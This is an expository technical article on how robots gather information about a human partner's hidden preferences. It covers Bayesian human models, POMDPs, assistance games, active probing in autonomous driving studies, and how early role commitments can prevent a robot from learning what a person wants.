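# Active information gathering in human-robot collaboration: how a robot can learn what its partner wants before roles are fixed

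## Working with a person whose preferences are hidden

Active information gathering, in human-robot collaboration, means choosing some of a robot's actions for what the partner's response will reveal. It matters when the robot doesn't know something about what the person wants, such as which meal they are trying to cook or which half of the work they would rather do themselves. Asking is sometimes the right solution, but *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) points out that direct communication is often difficult because the person and the computer do not share a language. People also struggle to put their preferences into words, and even more to put them into numbers. The robot can instead learn from behaviour, either by watching what the person does or by acting so that the person's next choice reveals more.

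A very small example is enough for most of the theory. A person and a robot are playing a game in which they have to bring down a monster together. One partner must be bait and draw it into the open, and the other must be the shooter. Each of these roles has room for one, so once either partner has taken bait, the other has to shoot. The robot's own reward is 2 for bait and 1 for shooter. The person is one of two types, with equal probability: a type who values bait at 5 and shooter at 1, or a type who values bait at 1 and shooter at 5. The team's reward is the sum of what the two partners get. (All of these payoffs are invented for illustration.)

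| | Robot is bait, person shoots | Robot shoots, person is bait |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers bait | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Person prefers shooting | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The robot's own preference is mild and the person's is strong, so the person's type decides which division of the work is better. If the robot knew the person's type, it would shoot alongside the first type in the table and act as bait for the second.

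### What the robot assumes about the person

The *human reward* is a numerical description of what the person wants:

$$r(a_H;\theta)$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's action and $\theta$ is their type, which the person knows and the robot does not. For the bait-loving type in the example, $r(\text{bait};\theta)=5$.

The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible human rewards:

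$$b(\theta)=P(\theta \mid \text{everything observed so far})$$

In the example the belief starts at one half for each type.

To learn anything from behaviour the robot also needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act:

$$P(a_H \mid \theta, a_R)$$

The robot's action $a_R$ appears in this expression because it shapes the situation in which the person chooses, which makes active information gathering possible.

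Even with unlimited data, a robot cannot identify a person's goal without some assumption about how goals and behaviour are related, although it can identify how the physical world works (Hadfield-Menell, 2021, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*). A player who runs out as bait may like being bait, or may dislike it and have pressed the wrong button. Early work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out a reward function from observed behaviour, met the same difficulty. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, presented three early algorithms and named degeneracy as the main obstacle: a large set of different reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. This may not matter much for pure imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner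 can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. A robot choosing a different role from the person's cannot rely on imitation, because it has to behave differently from the person.

Given a human model, the *Bayes update* turns an observed action into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{P(a_H\mid\theta,a_R)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a_H\mid\theta',a_R)\,b(\theta')}$$

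In words, each type gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what the person did.

The usual choice of human model in this field is the *noisily rational human*, also called Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(a_H\mid\theta,a_R)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q(a_H;\theta,a_R)\big)$$

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, but sometimes makes mistakes. $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect from an action, including rewards that come later, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta=0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the model approaches someone who always picks the best action. Hadfield-Menell traces the model's use in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to Ramachandran and Amir.

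Now suppose both roles are still open, the person takes bait, and the robot's model has $\beta=0.5$. Suppose too that the person looks only at their own reward and ignores the robot's share. The bait-loving type compares 5 with 1 and takes bait with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.5\times5}}{e^{0.5\times5}+e^{0.5\times1}}=\frac{12.2}{12.2+1.6}\approx0.88$$

The other type takes bait only by mistake, with probability 0.12. The update is then

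$$b'(\text{prefers bait})=\frac{0.88\times0.5}{0.88\times0.5+0.12\times0.5}=0.88$$

One choice has moved the robot from even odds to fairly confident. Its confidence depends heavily on $\beta$, which is a guess about the person. With $\beta=0$, the same choice would not have changed the robot's belief.

### A measure of uncertainty

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. In bits, it is

$$H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

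The entropy of the robot's belief is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the person's type. An even belief over two types has an entropy of 1 bit, a belief of 0.88 against 0.12 has about 0.53 bits, and certainty has 0.

Before it acts, the robot does not know how the person will respond, so it has to average over the possible responses. The *expected information gain* of a robot action is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

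$$IG(a_R)=H(b)-\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid b,a_R)\,H(b')$$

When both roles are open in the example, the robot would have 0.53 bits of uncertainty left whichever one the person chose, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. A surprising response can raise the entropy after a run of consistent evidence, but the average entropy over possible responses cannot exceed the current entropy if the robot computes that average with its own probabilities.

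A robot can be designed to choose its actions solely to gain information. In *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012), a person had to communicate a task to a simulated robot using only the space bar. The task was to put one of three balls at one of four distances from one of the other two, which makes 24 possibilities, or about 4.6 bits if all are equally likely. The robot could light up a ball, as if asking about it, or pick one up and slide it around. Every half second it looked 2.5 seconds ahead and took the action with the lowest total expected entropy. It announced that it knew the task once the probability of one possibility passed 0.98. Minimizing entropy made sense as the sole objective because the robot only had to identify the task. A robot that also has work to do needs some way to weigh information against progress.

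Fern and Tadepalli found a case in which the entropy of an assistant's belief about a person's goal limits how many offers of help it should expect to waste. The assistant offers help before each of the person's actions, for instance by opening a door the person might want to walk through. Useful help earns 1 point, and the person ignores useless help, with no penalty. A simple policy is to offer whatever suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each time the person declines, the total probability of the remaining goals falls by at least half. A goal that began with probability $p$ can therefore cause at most $\log_2(1/p)$ wasted offers. Averaged over the initial belief, this limit equals the belief's entropy, so with two equally likely goals the assistant should expect to waste at most one offer. The proof assumes that unwanted help does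 no harm, but in the bait-and-shooter game the robot's move can take away the role the person wanted.

### Why the best plan includes finding out

The general model for trading off reward and information is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP: a model of sequential decisions in which part of the state is hidden. It consists of states, actions, observations and rewards, with probabilities for how actions change the state and for what the robot then observes. For a robot with a human partner, the hidden part of the state is the person's type, and the observation is what the person does next. The best achievable value from a belief $b$ satisfies

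$$V(b)=\max_{a_R}\Big[R(b,a_R)+\gamma\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid b,a_R)\,V(b')\Big]$$

The first term is the immediate reward the robot expects. The second is the reward it can expect later from whichever belief it ends up with, discounted by $\gamma$. Gathering information raises the value only through this second term, so the equation needs no separate bonus for curiosity. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) note in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* that for a finite horizon the optimal value is a convex function of the belief. This means that the optimal value, averaged over the beliefs that new information could produce, is at least as high as the value under the current belief.

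The textbook case is the tiger problem, which Lauri and colleagues use as their running example. One of two doors hides a treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent can open a door or listen, which has a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at even odds is worth −45 on average. After one report, opening the safer-looking door is still worth −6.5, because the 15% chance of the tiger outweighs the 85% chance of the treasure. If a second report agrees with the first, the agent is 97% sure which door is safe, and opening it is worth about +6.7. If the reports disagree, the agent is back to even odds. The plan with the highest expected reward therefore starts with listening, even though listening itself never earns a reward.

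Listening is unusual because it gathers information while changing little else. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) stress that a POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gain information, because in general every action does both. Stopping to ask for directions delays a robot, and a robot that drives into a dead end learns something from the crash. They also explain that an agent that acts as if the most probable state were true has no reason to stop and look at a map, because it ignores its own uncertainty. Systems that assist people have often worked this way. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), a paper on software that helps a person control a robot, describes many earlier methods as predicting the user's most likely goal and then assisting with it. Its own method plans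 using the probabilities of all the user's possible goals.

POMDPs were applied to assistance somewhat earlier. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an "assistant POMDP" in which the user's goal is the hidden state. In their longer 2014 article of the same name, they call the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The assistant sees the world and everything the person does, but not the goal, and it earns reward only as the person does. They proved that even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as planning in POMDPs generally, and computer scientists believe it has no efficient exact algorithm. In the cases behind the proof, the person's actions give practically no information about the goal until the end, when the assistant can no longer use it. Fern and colleagues expected problems to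 be more tractable when behaviour is informative earlier, which was part of their reason for studying the narrower version in which help is harmless.

Later work on supportive robots made the connection to information gathering explicit. *How to be Helpful?* (2017) treats user preferences as hidden state and notes that the same framework can include communicative actions, which the robot takes to trigger an observation that resolves an uncertainty.

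### When the person is planning too

All of these models treat the person as part of the environment. Given a goal, the person acts in a fixed way, and the robot plans around it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where this assumption can fail. A person and a robot prepare a meal together, one ingredient at a time, and the robot does not know whether the person wants a sandwich or tomato soup. If the person chooses ingredients based only on the recipe and what is already on the counter, the robot faces a POMDP. But if the person also considers what the robot will conclude from each choice, the person's actions depend on the robot's belief as well as influencing it, and an ordinary POMDP no longer describes the situation.

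The model for that second case is the *assistance game*, a cooperative game in which human and robot share one reward that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name in its title and identified two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward through inverse reinforcement learning and adopt it as its own. First, a robot that learns that a person wants coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. Second, inverse reinforcement learning treats the robot as a passive observer of someone acting efficiently, so the robot cannot ask what a button does or try things out under guidance.

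Formally, the game has world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for how the world changes, a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, a reward function $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$, a starting distribution and a discount factor. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. Both players then act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The bait-and-shooter example fits this definition if the shared reward is the sum of the robot's and the person's values. Both sides know the robot's values (2 and 1), but the robot has to infer the person's (5 and 1).

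Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the common reward in this definition is enough to give the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, so a designer doesn't have to write either into the objective. As in the tiger problem, better knowledge of $\theta$ leads to better decisions later, so an optimal robot gives up some immediate reward to gain that knowledge when the expected benefit is larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the search for the best pair of strategies reduces to a single POMDP, whose hidden state is the world state together with $\theta$. Some optimal pair therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that both the human and the robot can compute this belief, given the human's strategy, because they know the starting probabilities and see the same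 actions.

The reduction produces a POMDP that is hard to solve, because each "action" has to specify what the human would do under every possible reward, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of rewards. With four actions per player (three ingredients or nothing), there are 64 combinations to consider at each step for two recipes and 16,384 for six. Malik and colleagues avoided most of this computation by noticing that the human, who has full information, will respond to any given robot plan in a way the planner can compute directly. In a version with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and it ran out of memory at four. Their method handled six in about 0.3 seconds. It also works when the human is noisily rather than perfectly rational, which the original reduction did not allow.

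Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a more basic concern that faster planning does not address. The optimal pair of strategies is the best that two players could do if someone programmed both in advance, but nobody can program the person. One recent response is to let both sides learn their strategies through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for doing this without a central planner. It measures them against a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight, but it still assumes that the human follows an algorithm.

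## Probing a person instead of only watching

The best joint strategy for a person and a robot is too hard to compute in most tasks with continuous movement, such as driving. The robot can still seek information about the person by looking for actions that different types of people would respond to differently. An *information-gathering action* is one that a robot chooses at least partly because the person's response will reduce the robot's uncertainty about them.

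Under this definition, an action counts as information gathering only if its expected information gain is above zero and that gain helped to decide the robot's choice. Suppose a robot car is driving beside a person who is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car keeps to its lane, both types of driver carry on as before and the car learns nothing. If it edges towards the person's lane, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2 (invented numbers). Edging over then has an expected gain of about 0.40 bits, out of the car's initial uncertainty of 1 bit. A car that swerves around a pothole may learn just as much, but the swerve is not an information-gathering action because the car would have swerved anyway.

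Control theory has a broader term, *dual control effect*, that does cover the swerve. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) explains that an action has this effect if it can change how uncertain the robot will be about something hidden, whatever the reason for taking it.

### Watching, asking and signalling

A robot that infers goals passively applies the same Bayes update to whatever the person does, often using a human model of the form $P(a_H\mid\theta)$, which leaves out the robot's actions. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this an observational model, because it treats the robot purely as an observer. Under such a model every robot action has the same expected information gain, so the robot can't choose between actions by how much they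 would reveal. Probing needs a conditional model, in which the person's behaviour depends on what the robot does. Pandya and colleagues use theirs for other purposes, to keep the robot out of the way of a person who has settled on a goal and to steer a person who is hesitating.

Some research on "active" goal recognition doesn't involve probing. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) describe an observer who can place one monitor in a grid to find out which of two goals someone is heading for. A monitor on the way to both goals will probably go off but reveal little, while one that only one of the routes crosses is informative whether or not it goes off. The observer chooses only where to look, and the person does not react to the observer, whereas a probing robot changes what the person does.

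Asking a question also changes what the person does next, and the same formula for expected information gain applies. People step outside the task to answer a question, usually knowing what the robot is trying to learn, whereas they respond to a probe by carrying on with the task. Probing therefore needs no shared language, but it disturbs the task, and the robot has to interpret a response that the person may not have meant as a message. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats comparisons, physical corrections, orders and even a designer's attempt to write down a reward as further evidence about what a person wants. Each kind of evidence needs its own model of how people produce it.

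A robot can also move in a way that gives the person information about its own intent. Dragan describes a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, which swings further to the right than it needs to so that an onlooker can tell early which bottle it is reaching for. If $b_H$ is the person's belief about the robot's goal $\theta_R$, the arm maximizes $b_H'(\theta_R)$, the probability that the person will assign to the robot's actual goal. A probing robot instead tries to reduce the entropy of its own belief about the person. One movement can do both. For example, a car that creeps into a junction signals an intent to go, and its driver or software finds out whether anyone will let it.

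### The 2016 algorithm

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that most later work on probing by robot cars builds on or uses as a comparison. The robot sees the physical state $x$, which includes the position, heading and speed of both cars, but not the person's internal state $\theta$, which might be a goal, a preference or a driving style. Both drivers' actions change $x$, while $\theta$ stays fixed throughout the interaction.

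With a model of how a person of each type behaves, this is a POMDP, and an exact solution would probe whenever probing paid. Since such problems are intractable with continuous states and actions, most earlier systems had estimated $\theta$ passively and planned with the estimate. Sadigh and colleagues went to the other extreme and replaced the robot's reward with the fall in entropy at each step:

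$$r_R=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})$$

Over a plan of $N$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $H(b_0)-H(b_N)$. The robot already knows $H(b_0)$, so the best plan has the lowest expected final entropy. A plan can make the robot more uncertain along the way without penalty, as long as its expected final entropy is low.

To predict $b_N$, the robot has to predict what the person will do. The method assumes that the person knows the robot's whole plan $\mathbf a_R$ in advance, takes it as given, and chooses the actions that are best for them:

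$$\mathbf a_H^*(\mathbf a_R;\theta)=\arg\max_{\mathbf a_H}R_H(x_0,\mathbf a_R,\mathbf a_H;\theta)$$

Here $R_H$ is the person's total reward over the $N$ steps. This best-response assumption avoids an endless regress in which the person and the robot each try to influence the other. The assumption is strong, since a real driver can't see the next few seconds of a robot's plan. The robot predicts a perfect best response from each type only when it plans. When it updates its belief, it treats the person as noisily rational, so an imperfect response does not rule a type out.

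The robot plans over a short horizon, carries out the beginning of the plan, observes the person and then plans again. This is *model predictive control*, or MPC. To find a good plan, the method starts from a candidate and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most improves the objective. That direction depends on how the person's response will shift when the robot's plan does:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf a_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial\mathbf a_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial\mathbf a_H}\,\frac{\partial\mathbf a_H^*}{\partial\mathbf a_R}$$

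The last factor looks hard to calculate, because $\mathbf a_H^*$ is itself the solution to an optimization problem. But at the person's best response, a small change in their actions brings no first-order gain, so $\partial R_H/\partial\mathbf a_H=0$. This must stay true as the robot's plan varies. Differentiating it with respect to $\mathbf a_R$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathbf a_H^*}{\partial\mathbf a_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial\mathbf a_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial\mathbf a_H\,\partial\mathbf a_R}$$

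In a toy case, a driver chooses a speed $v$ with reward $-(v-1)^2-w\,d\,v$, where $d$ is how far the robot car has moved into the driver's lane and $w$ is how much the driver cares about a collision. The best speed is $1-wd/2$, and the formula gives its slope with respect to $d$ as $-w/2$. If the robot stays out of the lane, every driver chooses speed 1. If it moves in by 0.5, a driver with $w=1.6$ slows to 0.6, while a driver with $w=0.2$ slows only to 0.95. By following the gradient, the planner can find that moving over separates the two types, although nobody programmed it to nudge. Dragan acknowledges that this kind of search can also get stuck in a poor plan when a better one lies further away.

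A car that cared only about entropy might cause a crash to see who brakes. The version that Sadigh and colleagues tested therefore adds the robot's ordinary task reward, which includes avoiding collisions:

$$r_R=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much entropy reduction is worth one unit of task reward. The theory doesn't determine its value, so Sadigh and colleagues chose it by experiment. Dragan's overview puts $\lambda$ on the information term instead, so a larger $\lambda$ there means more probing. A full POMDP solution would need no weight. Sadigh and colleagues claim only that their method estimates the person's state better, and they leave open how best to balance this against the task.

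### Three manoeuvres and eight drivers

The experiments asked whether a robot car could tell attentive drivers from distracted ones. A baseline car planned to avoid collisions and updated its belief passively. The probing car added the information term, and three manoeuvres came out of the optimization:

- On a highway with the person in the next lane, it nudged into that lane. An attentive driver slows down to make room or speeds up to close the gap, while a distracted driver may carry on at the same speed.
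- On a highway with the person behind, it braked slightly. An attentive driver brakes too, and a distracted driver lets the gap shrink.
- At an intersection, it inched forward. An attentive driver slows down, and a distracted driver doesn't.

The passive car kept to its lane on the highway and waited at the intersection. Both types of driver had little to react to, so their behaviour looked much the same.

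The robot needed a reward function for each type of driver. Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a general one from demonstrations in a driving simulator. They adjusted its weights by hand, giving the distracted driver a lower weight on avoiding collisions. Of the features they describe, only collision avoidance depends on where the other car is, so this weight controls how strongly the driver reacts to a probe. With simulated drivers who followed these models exactly, the probing car ended up with a more accurate belief about the driver's type than the passive car did in every situation. The passive car sometimes got the type wrong.

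Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in the user study, all with a licence and at least two years of driving experience. They drove in a 2D simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the attentive condition they had to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in the distracted condition they played a game on a phone. Each participant drove in both conditions with both the probing and the passive car, in a balanced order.

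Averaged across the probing and passive cars, the robot assigned a mean probability of .66 to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and .34 when the driver was distracted. The effect of probing appears in the interaction between the type of car and the driver's state. Compared with the passive car, the probing car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" for attentive drivers and a lower one for distracted drivers, so probing made the estimate more accurate in both groups. The probing car also responded to what it learned. With distracted drivers, it returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection, as one would expect from the collision term in its objective.

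The F values, $F=3080.3$ for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers and $F=1444.8$ for the interaction, are weaker evidence than their size suggests. An F value compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation left over, and for a real effect it grows with the number of measurements. Here the measurement was the robot's belief over time. The robot calculates each belief from the one before, so the readings from one drive are far from independent.

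A rough calculation shows that the F of 3,080 must be so large mainly because the analysis used repeated readings from each person. Suppose it had instead used one number per person, the difference between their attentive and distracted averages. With 8 people and a mean difference of .32, an F that large would require the eight differences to have a standard deviation of only about .016, and people are very unlikely to be that alike. Sampling the belief twice as often could raise F much further without adding another driver. The study is good evidence that the effect was consistent in these recordings. Whether it holds for other drivers depends on how much people vary, and the study provides little information about that because it tested only eight young adults in a simulator, with one kind of distraction.

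The hidden state in this study was attention, which the experimenters set by instruction, so they had a right answer to check the robot's estimate against. A right answer is harder to obtain for a preference. Attention was also easier to detect in one respect, because anyone who sees a car cutting in has to react immediately. A person who would rather be the shooter than the bait may not show that preference through an immediate reaction.

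The model represents distracted drivers, who fail to notice the other car, as if they cared less about hitting it. That may be good enough to predict whether they will brake, but a robot that tried to help these drivers by using the same numbers as their reward would act as if they didn't much mind crashing.

Sadigh and colleagues expected the approach to extend to learning a person's goals. A robot sharing control with a person might deliberately commit to one goal to see whether the person objects. This can work only while the person can still object. They had not tested whether people would accept probes, or whether a probe might change the person.

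### Making probing pay for itself

An extended journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that active probing improved efficiency as well as estimation. But a fixed bonus for information can make a robot probe even when what it learns would not change its actions. Hu and Fisac class the method as *explicit* dual control, in which a designer adds a probing term and must tune its weight. They propose an *implicit* alternative that approximates the POMDP solution directly and has no information term.

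The planner builds a tree of possible futures. Each branch represents one way the person might respond, and the planner updates the robot's belief accordingly. The robot's later actions can differ between branches, so a probe improves the plan only if the robot would use the person's response to choose better actions. The tree grows exponentially, so after a few steps the planner stops branching and extends each future without further learning.

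Hu and Fisac tested this on simulated driving, with 100 trials for each setting of each planner. In one scenario, the hidden variables were how focused the other driver was and which lane they preferred. The planner with an entropy bonus also kept collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher than the implicit planner's, even after tuning. In one trial, the implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds, while a non-probing planner was still stuck behind the same driver after 10 and had not detected that the driver would make room. Both probing planners took about 0.48 seconds to compute each decision with one other person and about 4 seconds with three, which is too slow for a simulation that moved in steps of 0.2 seconds.

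*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 600 simulated merges per planner. Half of the other drivers were cautious and would yield, and the rest were aggressive. None of the planners caused a collision.

| Planner | Driving cost | Merged in front | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts reactions, no probing | 109.7 | 24.6% | 0.43 s |
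| Explicit dual control (information bonus) | 80.6 | 47.3% | 0.43 s |
| Implicit dual control | 68.9 | 43.0% | 1.15 s |
| Switches between planners | 72.3 | 44.8% | 0.31 s |

The explicit planner merged in front most often but at a higher cost than the implicit one, which fits the paper's explanation that it sometimes probes unnecessarily. Its bonus was a simple formula based on the robot's uncertainty and the distance between the cars, so the comparison did not directly test the 2016 entropy objective. The planner in the first row keeps no belief about the driver's type, so its higher cost reflects a lack of learning as well as a lack of probing.

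The switching planner in the last row uses a neural network to pick the simplest method that should do well in the current situation. In these simulations, it used implicit dual control in only 1.4% of time steps and still got most of the benefit, so probing was rarely necessary. In a typical case, the car accelerated briefly, saw the other driver yield, and no longer needed the more computationally demanding planner.

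A robot also needs to decide when to stop probing. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, keep an explicit information term but tie it to a measure they call clarity, $c=1/(1+\text{variance})$, which approaches 1 as the robot becomes sure of the driver's type. The planner's cost function includes a penalty proportional to $1-c$. Assuming the driver's type stays fixed, they prove that the extra cost the planner accepts for information is at most the penalty's weight times the current $1-c$, plus any optimization error. An entropy bonus shrinks in a similar way, since a robot can't gain more bits than it lacks. Their design is more distinctive in also using clarity to set the safety margin, so the car leaves more room while it is unsure.

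In 500 simulated lane merges per method, their planner succeeded in 94.6% and collided in 1.2%. Their re-implementation of the approach by Sadigh and colleagues succeeded in 86.6% and collided in 3.0%, and the implicit planner of Hu and Fisac succeeded in 91.4% and collided in 1.6%. The two better planners had six and eight crashes, too few to rank them on safety. A separate set of 2,880 runs tested the effect of the adjustable margin. Without it, the probing car collided in 2.1% of runs, compared with 0.9% for the full method. A car with a fixed, cautious margin collided in only 0.5%, but it took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 5.6.

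*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses implicit dual control to extend probing to roads with several lanes and up to five reacting cars. In one simulated episode, the robot car drifts slightly towards the next lane, a car there speeds up to close the gap, and the robot infers that its driver is aggressive and waits for it to pass. In another, a robot car on a roundabout tests whether a driver will let it reach its exit, and goes round again if not. A neural network settles about three quarters of the planner's discrete choices in advance, making the planner 2.5 times faster on average but still too slow for real time. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) minimizes expected future entropy, much as the 2016 method did, but also tries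 to influence the other driver. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) adapts the 2016 method as a baseline for working out which goal a person is pursuing.

The dual-control comparisons all use simulated drivers. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, these drivers follow the same behaviour model that the planner assumes. This is a fair way to compare planners, but it can't show what happens when a real person responds to a probe in a way the model doesn't allow for.

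In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2016 method requires a lot of computation even for one person, because it has to solve the person's optimization problem inside the robot's. They replace the inner problem with a neural network that predicts how someone with a given personality will walk through a crowd. Their robot then moves to provoke revealing reactions from many people at once. In simulations with tens of people, this reduced the error in the personality estimates by 29.2% compared with passive observation, and the uncertainty by 79.9%. The robot's confidence improved much more than its accuracy, although the two percentages measure different things. In two studies with adult volunteers, the robot's movements also drew out behaviour that helped it estimate personality.

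## How an early commitment can hide what a person wants

A car that nudges towards another lane leaves the other driver several ways to react, but some robot actions leave the person far fewer. A *role* is a part of a joint task that only one partner can take, such as bait in the monster game. Taking a role is a *commitment*, a robot action that removes some of the person's options or the robot's own later options. If the robot commits before the person has chosen, it may never find out what the person would have chosen.

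The argument for this has four steps:

1. The robot learns about the person's reward only by watching what the person does.
2. An action is evidence about that reward only if people with different rewards would take it with different probabilities.
3. Once the robot has taken a role, the person may have only one action left.
4. A person with only one action left takes it, whatever their reward.

The robot's belief after seeing the person act is therefore the same as its belief before. In the Bayes update, every possible reward predicts the observed action with probability 1, so

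$$b'(\theta)=\frac{1\times b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}1\times b(\theta')}=b(\theta)$$

The result is the same however rational the person is. The noisily rational model divides probability among the available actions, so when only one action is available, it has probability 1 at any value of $\beta$.

In the monster game, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the person's type. If it takes the bait role at once, both types shoot, so the robot still has 1 bit of uncertainty. If it waits, and the person always picks the role they prefer, the expected gain is 1 bit of information. For a less reliable person with $\beta=0.5$, the expected gain from waiting is 0.47 bits, and the gain from taking the bait role is still 0.

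Playing more rounds doesn't teach the robot what the person prefers. At even odds, the team earns an average of 5 if the robot takes bait and 4 if it shoots, so a robot that plans only with its current belief takes bait. The person then shoots with either preference, so the belief stays even and the robot takes bait again in the next round. A robot can often correct a mistaken belief when the person does something unexpected, but here the person's response is always the one the robot expects. If the person prefers bait, the team earns 3 in every round when it could earn 6.

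A careless update can be worse than no learning. Suppose the robot scores each type by how much the team earns from the observed action, without considering the person's alternatives. When the robot is bait and the person shoots, the team earns 7 if the person likes shooting and 3 if not. At $\beta=0.5$, the odds become $e^{3.5}$ to $e^{1.5}$, so the robot assigns an 88% probability to the person liking shooting. It would assign the same probability if the person had chosen freely, and the probability would rise with every further round.

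Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) guard against this mistake in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*. Their robot gives the same likelihood to every reward under which the observed action was the best one available. A forced action is the best available under every reward, so it does not change the robot's belief about what the person wants.

### A spaceship and a dishwasher

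Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with Team Space Fortress, a simulated task much like the monster game. A person and a robot have to defeat an enemy spaceship, with one acting as bait and the other as shooter. Each partner has to move into position before acting, and once one is in position for a role, the other can't take it. In their example, the person strongly prefers to be bait and the robot slightly prefers it.

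A robot that plans to gather information waits on its first turn. It sees the person move into position as bait, updates its belief about what the person wants, and becomes the shooter. Two other robots immediately become the bait, so the person has to shoot. One of them plans with its current belief. The other, based on assistance games, expects the person to choose actions partly to teach it, but the person has only one action available and can't teach it anything by choosing that action.

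In the dishwasher example, the numbers are smaller and the problem with committing early is less obvious. A person and a robot have to unload three bowls and one cup, and the team earns 1 point for each object. The robot also gets 7 points for handling the cup and 4 for each bowl. The person gets 10 for the cup and 4 for each bowl, but the robot assigns equal probability to the person getting 4 for the cup and 10 for each bowl.

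If the robot reaches for the cup, the person has to take a bowl, and each of them then takes one of the last two bowls. If the robot takes a bowl first, the person can choose between the cup and a bowl, and takes the cup. Counting 1 point for every object, the totals are:

$$\text{cup first: }(7+1)+3\times(4+1)=23$$

$$\text{bowl first: }(10+1)+3\times(4+1)=26$$

Zhao and colleagues report 22 and 25 because they count only one of the two points for the last pair of bowls. The difference is 3 either way. The cup is worth 6 more points than a bowl to the person but only 3 more to the robot, so the team scores 3 more when the person has it.

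Neither opening can be undone, since nobody puts the object back. If the robot takes a bowl, the person can still choose between a bowl and the cup, but if it takes the only cup, only bowls remain. With a second cup in the machine, the robot could take one and still learn which kind the person prefers. Taking a bowl first doesn't lower the total in this example even if the person prefers bowls, because the robot can still pick up the cup afterwards, and both openings then lead to a total of 35.

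### When the person can still object

In practice, a person can usually still complain, hesitate, or try to take the role the robot chose. Any of these could reveal a preference, but only if people who mind the robot's choice react differently from people who don't.

Suppose the robot claims the bait role but will give it up if the person objects. A person who prefers shooting never objects. A person who prefers bait goes along with the robot with probability $c$ and otherwise objects. Using invented values of $c$, the robot can expect the response to provide 0.49 bits of information about the person's preference if $c=0.3$, but only 0.05 bits if $c=0.9$. With $c=0.9$, the absence of an objection raises the probability that the person prefers shooting from 0.50 to just 0.53. At $c=1$ the gain is zero, as it was when the person had no alternative. The robot's claim can therefore hide a preference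 without physically closing a role, if the person is likely enough to go along with it.

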